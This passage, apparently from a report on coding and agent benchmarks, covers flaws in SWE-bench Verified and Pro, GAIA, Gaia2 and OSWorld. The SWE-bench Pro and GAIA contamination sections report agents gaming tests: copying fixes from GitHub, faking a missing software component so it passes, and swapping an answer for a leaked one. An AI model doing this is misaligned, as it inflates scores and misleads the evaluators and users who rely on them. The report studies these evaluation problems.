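The new tests for the 53 disputed tasks at first required details specific to the gold patch, the same fault OpenAI found in many of the original tests. The researchers corrected them, but some of the other new tests may also be too demanding. In django-10973, the developers wanted Django to pass a database password through an environment variable, which must contain text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches didn't, so they failed a new test that used a non-text password, such as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue mentions only the new way of passing the password, so a reviewer could also call the test too wide.

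Brand and Denain raised a similar concern in their comments on the study by Wang and colleagues. If only the gold patch can pass the added tests, the task becomes harder or even impossible. The 19.8% is therefore less certain than the 7.8%. Both figures come from agents that scored below 80%, and the share of wrong patches may differ for newer models.

The effects of overly strict and overly weak tests don't simply cancel out, because the two kinds of test affect different tasks and an agent that guesses hidden requirements well may still make careless repairs.

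### Solutions in the issue text

Sometimes an agent can find the fix in the bug report. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined the 112 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an early GPT-4 agent had solved. In 37 of them (33%), the solution appeared in the issue or the comments below it. The researchers called these solution leaks and argued that copying a fix doesn't demonstrate problem-solving. One SymPy report from the original SWE-bench contained the exact code needed for the repair. Excluding the 37 leaks and 25 incorrect or incomplete repairs lowered the agent's score from 22.4% to 10.0%.

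Brand and Denain, who regard such hints as a normal part of bug reports, say the agent sees only the issue's title and main text. Aleithan and colleagues also counted comments, which they described as part of the model's input. A comment can contain a solution that developers worked out after the user reported the problem, but this helps the agent only if it sees the comments.

The remaining hints are a flaw only if the score is meant to show that agents can find the cause of a bug unaided. The 33% figure doesn't show how much the hints helped, because it covers only tasks the agent solved. If the tasks it failed contained solutions just as often, the hints may have made little difference.

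### Withdrawal and a warning label

OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, until better tests were available. OpenAI's evidence is a good reason to distrust small differences between leading models. It is weaker support for the conclusion about improvements, because OpenAI showed that models remembered some tasks but didn't measure how much this had raised their scores.

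Anthropic continued to report results. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe how the company searched for tasks that showed signs of memorisation and excluded them from its headline scores. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its benchmark page but gives no reason there, and the page still cites the estimate of 5 to 10%.

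## SWE-bench Pro and coding tests on newer or private code

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. As in SWE-bench, an agent must change the code of a real project, and hidden tests check the change. Scale designed it to have longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified and to use code that models were less likely to have memorised. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation five months later.

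### Longer tasks from less familiar code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three splits.

| Split | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can see the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, kept for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from startups | Private, but Scale publishes scores |

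The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect AI developers to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. This is a guess, and the code is as easy to download as any other public code. The commercial split gives stronger protection because its code was never public.

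Scale built each task from two consecutive commits (saved versions of a project), the second of which fixed a bug or added a feature. It left out the smallest changes and took at most about 100 tasks from any one repository. The average human solution changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. The public tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

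Developers often explain their commits badly or not at all, so Scale had people write a description of each task. Each description contains a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of new functions and classes. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a backup source of data for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements specify the exact label for the new source, `google_books`, and what the agent should do if Google returns more than one result.

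These details keep the tests from failing an agent just because it chose a different name. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the fall to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions, although an agent without the requirements also knows less about what to build. With these details included, the benchmark mostly measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification.

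### Scores on public and commercial tasks

GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public split in Scale's first results. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Some of this rise came from looser limits on the runs. Scale had stopped GPT-5 after 50 turns or $2 per task. At a higher reasoning setting, the same model scored 25.9% with those limits and 41.8% without the cost limit. OpenAI doesn't name the model that scored 80.3%, but it was probably Claude Fable 5. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, republishes a list of self-reported scores in which that model has 80.0%. By 9 November 2026, the highest score on the list was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. The highest score on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which shows Scale's own runs, is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but the leaderboard doesn't include the newest models.

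Scale has also tested several models on the commercial split. The first two rows below come from Deng and colleagues, and the others come from Scale's leaderboards as Morph recorded them in September 2026.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
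| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

Scale AI's launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), presents the commercial scores as a measure of "true generalization". All six models did worse on private code, as they would if they had memorised some of the public solutions. But the startups' code may also be harder to work with, and comparing the scores doesn't show which explanation is right. There are only 276 commercial tasks, so the higher commercial scores are also uncertain by about 6 points either way.

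### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI published an audit of the public split in July 2026. An automated filter used the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the split). In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

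It sorted the faults into four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** are what OpenAI's earlier audit called narrow tests.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. In an Open Library task reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.
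- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete solution can pass.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation and didn't name a replacement. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

OpenAI competes on this benchmark and was behind when it published the audit. Its best self-reported score on Morph's list is 64.6%, about 15 points below Claude Fable 5. Other evidence is therefore useful, and there is a good deal of it. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. Weak tests were among the most common problems. One task required forum software to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied one. A commenter who had audited the whole public split estimated that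 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models judge whether each task's tests could reject a correct solution. Both models flagged 35% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, compared with 23% of SWE-bench Verified. In a trial on tasks with known faults, the pair caught 78% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks whose tests were too strict. They wrongly flagged 4% of sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark where Aggarwal and Hu could measure this. A quality screen for *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a test-writing benchmark, rejected 37% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks.

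These percentages are close to OpenAI's, but the audits looked for different faults. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for overly strict tests, while the *SWEPatchTest* screen also penalised weak ones. OpenAI's estimate doesn't look inflated, though all of these audits except perhaps the commenter's used language models, which may share blind spots.

### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

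A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 65.9%, or 482 tasks.

But low test coverage makes a task easier to pass. The engineers chose it more often than any other fault for 9.4% of the split, or about 69 tasks, while the review by agents put the figure at 4.1%, or about 30. Only the other broken tasks would block a correct solution.

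| | Engineers | Agents and researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 249 | 200 |
| Mainly weak tests | about 69 | about 30 |
| Tasks that may reject correct solutions | about 180 | about 170 |
| Maximum score if nothing could pass those tasks | 75% | 77% |
| Fewest of those tasks that the 80.3% model passed | 36 | 26 |

Weak tests therefore explain much of the puzzle, but the model must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or contradicted the description.

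The model could have guessed what those tests checked for. Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average. At that rate, the model would have passed about 56 of the 180 tasks, more than enough, but it would still have needed to pass 96% of all the other tasks to reach 80.3%.

The model that scored 80.3% could also have remembered or copied the original solutions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran the benchmark for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* and found that agents could search a project's stored history for the fix or download the corrected code from GitHub. In a test by Scale, one leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Scale blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of them, a loss of 114 tasks, or nearly 16 points on the public split. Nobody has shown that copying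 happened in the 80.3% run, but the effect is large enough that a score means little unless the tester says whether agents could reach the answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions, The Decoder reported.

### Scale's repaired version

Scale released a revised public split in September 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's estimate without disputing it, which is the closest Scale has come to replying. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original split.

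The 66% includes tasks that weren't necessarily unfair. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests when only a few mattered. Another 156 tasks (21%) had descriptions that omitted requirements or contradicted the tests. Engineers rewrote the description if it was at fault, and a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. They usually discarded the task if the tests were at fault.

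The new version also cuts off the agent's internet access, except to the model, and grades each solution in a fresh environment. Some agents that couldn't download a missing software component had made a fake one, which passed in the old environment.

Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), and the lowest score among the 11 systems tested was 87.2%. The repaired benchmark was therefore saturated for the best models as soon as it appeared, although a subset of 51 hard tasks still separates weaker systems, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%. An October copy of the Scale Labs leaderboard also lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2%.

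Some of the increase came from telling agents what output the tests required. In one task, software that lists installed Mac applications had to report `Sample`, but the agents' code reported `Sample.app` because the description didn't mention removing the `.app` ending. When the description included this requirement, all five systems in Scale's comparison solved the task.

The repairs probably left some weak tests. The engineers wrote no new tests apart from one added check, and classified only 34 tasks as having insufficient tests, about half as many as OpenAI's engineers had. One of their two final audits also started from failed attempts, so it couldn't catch an incomplete solution that passed. The new version also can't rule out memorisation, because the public fixes are older than the models tested, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

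### Tests that add recent issues

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live deal with memorisation by continually collecting new issues from GitHub, so testers can choose issues resolved after a model's training ended. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini scored nearly 30 points lower on tasks created after its release than on SWE-bench Verified, although the newer tasks may also have been harder.

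The tests still come from the developers' own fixes, so using new issues doesn't make the grading fairer. Scores from different months aren't directly comparable unless testers rerun the older models on the new tasks. The tasks also tend to be smaller than those in SWE-bench Pro. *ContextWeaver* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, reports that SWE-rebench's leaderboard set has 860 tasks. In 216 of them (25%), the human fix changes at least three files or 100 lines.

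### Private company code

Specific Labs instead licensed code from companies for Real-SWE, the small test mentioned earlier. In September 2026 it ran eight systems on ten tasks, eight times each. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. The agent must apply a different tax arrangement for each business, leave exempt customers untaxed, get rates from an outside tax service and report each settled sale back to it. The instructions describe what the company needs, and the agent must work out how to do it from the code and the connected services.

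The table compares the six models that also appear in Scale's results. Some of them ran in a different harness on each benchmark.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro V2 | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 16.2% |

The gaps range from 60 to 79 points. Memorisation probably explains only part of this. On the commercial leaderboard that Morph relays, the five highest-scoring models scored 5 to 16 points lower than on the public split. Some older models dropped further, by up to 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but their public and commercial runs may have had different limits on turns and cost. The shorter instructions and the need to work across several services probably matter more than memorisation. Specific Labs describes its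 prompts as "slightly underspecified", whereas Scale's engineers spent much of their time adding missing details to theirs.

With ten tasks, the scores are also very imprecise estimates of performance on company code in general. If all the tasks were equally hard, the 80 attempts behind the 38.8% would give a margin of error of about ±11 points. If Claude Fable 5.1 always solved some tasks and always failed the others, the repeated attempts would add no information and the margin would be about ±30 points.

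The code is private, so outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair, and Specific Labs has a commercial interest in showing that company code is difficult. Outsiders can't check the tests in SWE-bench Pro's commercial split either. Scale wrote those tasks in much the same way as the public ones, but its repairs covered only the public split.

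## GAIA: questions that need search, files and several steps

GAIA tests whether an AI assistant can look things up, read files and combine what it finds into one short answer, which takes no expertise to check. Researchers from Meta, the AI platform Hugging Face and the agent project AutoGPT released it in November 2023. Its questions are simple for people but tedious, because the answer depends on a series of steps that all have to be right. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time, unless it notices its mistakes. Many other benchmark makers at the time were looking for questions that were ever harder for people, such as professional law exams, but models were already doing well on those.

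### Writing the questions

The 466 questions have three levels of difficulty, based roughly on how many steps and tools their human writers needed to answer them. The times and scores in the table come from the launch paper.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | At most 5 steps and one tool | 5 to 10 steps, several tools | Any number of steps and tools |
| Public questions with answers | 53 | 86 | 26 |
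| Questions with hidden answers | 93 | 159 | 49 |
| Average time for a person | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |
| People's score | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |

The 165 public questions form the validation set, which developers use while building their agents, and the other 301 form the test set. The launch paper gave the split as 166 and 300, but later work such as *SCOPE* (2025) uses 165 and 301.

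The researchers wrote the first questions themselves and gave them to paid annotators as examples. Each new question had to be based on a reliable source, such as a Wikipedia page or an attached file. The answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time and not appear in plain text on the internet. Two more annotators then answered each question independently. If they disagreed with the writer because the question was unclear, the researchers fixed or removed it.

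Of 623 draft questions, 68% were sound as written, but only 47% of the Level 3 drafts were. That makes about 424 sound drafts, so at least 40 or so of the final 466 questions must have been repaired. Annotators spent about two hours writing and checking each question.

### The astronaut question

One Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006. It shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller. NASA recruits astronauts in groups, and the agent must say who in the smaller astronaut's group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, and how many minutes that was. Anyone who never flew doesn't count. An agent could proceed as follows:

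1. Find the picture and identify the smaller astronaut.
2. Find out which group that astronaut belonged to and list its members.
3. Look up how long each member spent in space.
4. Remove those who never flew and pick the shortest remaining time.
5. Convert the time to minutes and write the answer in the requested format.

The reference answer is "White; 5876". Edward White, one of nine astronauts NASA selected in 1962, spent 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes in space. Another member of the group, Elliot See, died before his first flight, so an agent that failed to exclude people who never flew would answer with See's name and zero minutes.

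An agent can also find the right answer but lose the mark by formatting it wrongly. The standard instructions rule out articles, abbreviations, units and commas within numbers unless the question specifies otherwise. In the paper's examples, the grader accepted "Orange, White" for "orange, white" and a dollar sign before a sum of money, but it probably wouldn't accept an abbreviation. For a question about which city holds a collection of insect specimens, the reference answer is "Saint Petersburg". The web page that GPT-4 found spells it "St. Petersburg", so an agent that copied this spelling would probably lose the mark.

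The instructions for the astronaut question require a comma as the thousands separator, but the reference answer in the paper has none. An agent that follows the instructions and writes "White; 5,876" passes only if the grader ignores the comma instead of treating it as a break between two items in a list.

### From 15% to 93%

At launch, people scored 92% on GAIA, and GPT-4 scored about 15% with plugins that let it browse the web or run code. The researchers had to choose suitable plugins for each question by hand. They also typed the questions into a search engine and read the first page of results, which gave the answer to 7.4% of the Level 1 questions and none of the harder ones.

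By September 2024, the start-up Trase had achieved the best test-set score, 35.55%, according to its investor Red Cell Partners (*Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*). A month later, *Long Term Memory* (2024) reported 40.53% for Omne, a system built on two OpenAI models. In February 2025, OpenAI announced 67.36% for Deep Research, its web research product. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised this to 72.57%, according to Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks. OpenAI used the validation set, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the test-set scores.

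The highest score on the official *GAIA Leaderboard* is 93.36%, set in June 2026 by CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells AI agents. The table also shows the next six entries, as Steel.dev listed them in April 2026.

| System | Organisation | Test score | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v22 | CustomGPT.ai | 93.36% | Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models |
| OPS-Agentic-Search | Alibaba Cloud | 92.36% | Qwen, Claude 4.6, GPT-5, DeepSeek 3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
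| openJiuwen-deepagent | Suzhou AI Lab and Shuqian Tech | 92.36% | GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude |
| openJiuwen-deepagent (GPT5/Gemini) | openJiuwen | 91.69% | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Lemon Agent | Lenovo | 91.36% | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, o3 |
| JoinAI V2.2 | JoinAI-CMCC | 90.70% | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek 3.1, Qwen 3 |
| Nemotron-ToolOrchestra | NVIDIA | 90.37% | A small NVIDIA model that passes work to tools and larger models |

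The model names in the first row come from the company's blog post, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026). A July copy of the leaderboard lists different models for this entry and gives its Level 3 score as 87.76%, one question below the company's figure of 44 out of 49. Only the company's breakdown by level adds up to the overall score, so the leaderboard row probably contains an error.

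The top system answered 281 of the 301 questions correctly, three more than the second-place system. Its score of about 93% is slightly above the human score of 92%, but the difference is within the margin of error of about ±2.8 points.

### What the official leaderboard ranks

These entries all combine several models, so their scores can't be credited to any one model. CustomGPT.ai didn't train its own model. It used Claude for reasoning and Gemini for images, and focused on the harness, which checks each step repeatedly and has seven ways to fetch a web page in case some fail. The company says the project cost about $30,000 over five months, including $7,000 for running models.

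To enter, a team uploads a file with its answers. The team doesn't have to include the system's reasoning or release any code. CustomGPT.ai links to a public repository and Steel.dev describes Lenovo's agent as open-source, but for other entries outsiders may have little more than a name and a list of models. The maintainers can check whether an answer is right, but they often can't tell how the system arrived at it.

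The leaderboard's maintainers also say that they report only each system's best run, which favours teams that try often. Suppose a system has an even chance of answering each of 30 of the 301 questions correctly and always gets the same result on the rest. Its best score in ten runs would typically be about four questions, or 1.4 points, above its average. That is more than the gap between first and second place. Several teams have entered a series of versions. According to Red Cell Partners' page, Trase improved its score by studying its agents' mistakes on earlier tests. The answers stay hidden, but teams learn from each submission which version does better.

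### Princeton's runs of named agents

Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* page is more useful for comparing models, because it gives the model, the cost and the score at each level. The accompanying paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reports running 14 models on the validation set in two harnesses, Princeton's HAL Generalist Agent and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. The labels "high", "medium" and "low" show how much reasoning the model was allowed to do.

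| Model | Harness | All questions | Level 3 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (high) | HAL Generalist | 64.85% | 42.31% | $665.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) | HAL Generalist | 64.24% | 57.69% | $122.49 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | Open Deep Research | 62.80% | 38.46% | $359.83 |
| o4-mini (low) | HAL Generalist | 58.18% | 53.85% | $73.26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Open Deep Research | 57.58% | 42.31% | $1,686.07 |
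| DeepSeek V3 | HAL Generalist | 36.36% | 0% | $4.97 |

Claude Opus 4 ranked first by accuracy, with 107 correct answers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 106, but it cost more than five times as much. It answered 11 of the 26 Level 3 questions correctly, while Sonnet answered 15. A buyer would have little reason to choose Opus 4 on these results.

Princeton's best result is nearly 30 points below the best on the official leaderboard, even though the validation answers are public. The newest models Princeton tested date from August 2025, and it ran each combination once in a general-purpose harness. The leading teams used newer models, combined several of them and spent months working on GAIA. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes to the gap. In later Princeton runs, on a page titled *Benchmark*, the most accurate agent reached 79.2%.

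### Finding the answers during the test

The official leaderboard no longer accepts scores on the validation set, whose answers are public. Its maintainers call those scores "no longer informative". Contamination can happen during a run as well as in training, and NIST, the US standards institute, describes internet access as a common cause.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on three other question sets. They ran three agents from the search company Perplexity and searched the logs for copies of the questions and answers on Hugging Face. The agents found copies for about 1% of the questions in SimpleQA, 2 to 4% in GPQA and about 3% in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. In one log, the agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found.

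To check whether those questions were just easier, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Only 3% of questions were affected, so access to Hugging Face adds at most about half a point to a total score. The effect could be larger, since other websites may also carry the answers. It could be smaller for other products, because agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved anything from Hugging Face.

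Leaks can be much more common in older question sets. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research for leaks from any website. The agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions copied on many sites. It got 97.5% of the questions right when it had found both traces of the benchmark and the answer, and 84.4% when it had found only traces. This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions were equally hard. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that leaks affected the total score by up to 4% across the six question sets they tested.

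Neither study covered GAIA. If 3% of its validation questions leaked, a 15-point gain on those five or so questions would add less than one correct answer. If a quarter leaked, as in MedMCQA, a 13-point gain on about 40 questions would add roughly five correct answers, or 3 points. Either way, leaks during the search would explain only a small part of the rise from 15%.

The hidden answers protect the test set better, but anyone can still work out answers to its questions and post them. CustomGPT.ai says it blocked its system from GAIA's datasets and from sources of answers, but the list of answers submitted to the leaderboard isn't enough to confirm this.

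### Changing pages and unclear questions

GAIA relies on the live web, where sites can change or disappear. The question writers tried to guard against this by naming dates and versions. For example, one question uses the US butterfat standard for ice cream "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". Another is about how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at his record pace, using the distance on Wikipedia. It doesn't include a version of the page, but the answer is rounded to the nearest thousand hours, so a small correction to the distance probably wouldn't matter.

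Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay and suggested replacing broken questions every year. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also points out that the same agent can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, because agents fetch live search results.

The researchers also accepted that some ambiguous questions had probably survived their checks, but didn't estimate how many. The top-scoring system, from CustomGPT.ai, got 20 test questions wrong, so at most 20 (6.6%) can have a reference answer that no system could reach. Some questions it got right may still be ambiguous, because an agent can make the same assumption as the person who wrote the question. If most of the 20 it got wrong are faulty, the best systems are already close to the highest score possible.

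Making GAIA's questions unambiguous made them less natural. Real users often leave out details, and a good assistant would then ask what they meant or show its sources. GAIA doesn't test either behavior. Its questions are all in English, and none requires an agent to take an action that changes something, such as sending a message or booking a meeting.

### Gaia2: acting while the clock runs

Meta's successor, Gaia2, tests agents on tasks of that kind. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service, filled with data about an invented user. People wrote 800 of the 1,120 scenarios. The other 320 come from changing the conditions of 160 of these, each in two ways.

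GAIA sets no limit on how long an agent can take. In Gaia2, the clock keeps running while the model reasons, and new messages can arrive. In one scenario, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering the cab, wait three minutes and order one itself if nobody replies. An agent that reasons for five minutes will miss the deadline even if its plan is correct.

The grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of required actions. The agent must complete all of them with the right details, on time, and in the right order where order matters. It can look through the apps any number of times. In a test on 450 runs, the grader's verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time, and it wrongly failed about 5% of the successful runs.

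The table gives pass@1 scores, averaged over three runs, with the same simple harness for every model.

| Category | What it tests | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Making many changes in the right order | 69.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
| Search | Gathering information from the apps | 79.6% | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| Ambiguity | Asking when a request is unclear or impossible | 51.9% | 27.3% | 18.1% |
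| Adaptability | Reacting to events during the task | 40.4% | 42.1% | 17.5% |
| Time | Acting at the right moment | 0.0% | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Noise | Coping with tool failures and distractions | 35.4% | 31.2% | 20.4% |
| Agent2Agent | Working through other agents that control the apps | 17.9% | 32.5% | 20.4% |
| **Average** | | **42.1%** | **37.8%** | **25.8%** |

With high reasoning, GPT-5 did best on Search, the category closest to the original GAIA, and failed every Time scenario. More reasoning improved its overall score but made it worse at meeting deadlines. It scored 18.2% overall and 5.2% on Time with minimal reasoning, and 34.6% overall and 2.3% on Time with low reasoning.

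Froger and colleagues then repeated the Time scenarios without counting the model's thinking time. GPT-5 (high) rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore accounts for about a third of GPT-5's failures. The harness may have caused some of the rest, because it allows only one action at a time and some scenarios call for several at once. A Time score also depends on how fast the developer's servers respond, so the same model could score higher on faster hardware.

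Gaia2's private world also avoids the problem of changing web pages. Human testers could solve every scenario, but they took longer than any of the models, partly because of the software they had to use.

*ARE* (2025), the first paper on Gaia2, predicted rapid improvement. But in a June 2026 copy of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, GPT-5 (high) was still first with 42.1%. Meta had submitted all 16 entries, the latest in September 2025, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well newer models handle these tasks.

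## OSWorld: short tasks on a desktop computer

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use an ordinary computer for tasks such as adding page numbers to a document or saving a spreadsheet in another format. Researchers from the University of Hong Kong, Salesforce, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Waterloo released it in April 2024. It gives the agent real software and checks the result, while earlier tests of this kind mostly covered websites or a single program, or compared the agent's steps with one recorded solution.

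### The tasks and the machine

The 369 tasks run on a virtual machine with Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The programs include the Chrome browser, an email client, a media player, a code editor, the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice. About 27% of the tasks involve more than one program. Eight tasks use Google Drive and may fail to start because of network or account problems, so the maintainers let testers leave them out. Most testers do, and run the remaining 361.

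Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the benchmark. They took most of their task ideas from forums, tutorials and videos, and adapted 84 tasks from other benchmarks. They chose Ubuntu and mostly open-source programs largely to avoid copyright problems, although far more people use Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch AI considers this choice a minor weakness, because developers probably train their models on the more popular programs too.

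At each step, the agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. It replies with one or more lines of Python code that move the mouse, click or type. It can also reply WAIT, DONE or FAIL, where FAIL means the task is impossible. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task in their first tests, and most official runs now allow 100.

The median OSWorld task needs six actions (clicks, keystrokes or text entries), according to an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues cited by Epoch AI. Filling the background of an open image with green, for example, takes six. Only 5% of tasks need more than 50 actions. One of these tasks, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

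### One task, from receipts to verdict

In one task, a user asks the agent to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with the last few days' expenses. The test software puts the spreadsheet and pictures of the receipts on the virtual machine and opens the spreadsheet. The agent must find the receipts, read them and enter the transactions in the right cells.

When the agent replies DONE, the test software brings the spreadsheet's window to the front and copies the file from the virtual machine. It also downloads a reference copy that contains the correct entries. The function `compare_table` then compares chosen ranges of cells in the two files, allowing inexact matches.

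The agent can click on each cell and type, or write a script that edits the file, and the grader doesn't check which method it used. But if the agent saves its work under a different file name, it will probably fail, because the grader looks for the original name.

The evidence that a task was completed varies from task to task, so Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions. When a user wants the right addresses added to an email draft, for example, the grader reads the address field in the open window.

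### Tasks that can't be done

Thirty of the 369 tasks (8.1%) are deliberately impossible. Each requires something the program can't do, often because the feature no longer exists or because a forum user wrongly believed it existed. The agent passes these tasks only if it replies FAIL. Ten of the 26 GIMP tasks are impossible.

These tasks show whether an agent can tell when a task is impossible, but an agent can also pass them just by giving up. An agent that replied FAIL to everything would score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored in the first tests.

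It is also hard to be sure that a task is impossible. XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, gives an example in its post *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). One task asked for the background of the code editor VS Code to be customised. The group had marked it impossible because the editor has no suitable built-in option, but models found an extension that could do it.

### From 12% to 90%

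The computer science students who set the human baseline of 72.36% took a median of 112 seconds per task, but a significant number of tasks took them 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI expects that they spent much of this extra time learning unfamiliar programs. Xie and colleagues don't explain why the students failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Unclear instructions and faulty tasks may have caused some of the failures.

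The best agent at launch was GPT-4, which scored 12.24% using the accessibility tree. No model scored above 5.8% from screenshots alone, partly because the models often clicked in the wrong place. On 28 tasks that one agent handled fairly well, its success rate fell from 51% to as low as 15% when the researchers moved or shrank windows or cluttered the screen.

Later scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version that XLANG Lab released in July 2025. The table shows selected official results from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the lab's results dated 7 August 2026. A composite system is a larger program that uses one or more models, often one to plan the work and another to find where to click.

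| System | Type | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Single model | July 2025 | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single model | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single model | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Single model | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Single model | August 2026 | 86.0% |
| CoACT-1 | Composite | August 2025 | 60.8% |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Composite | December 2025 | 72.6% |
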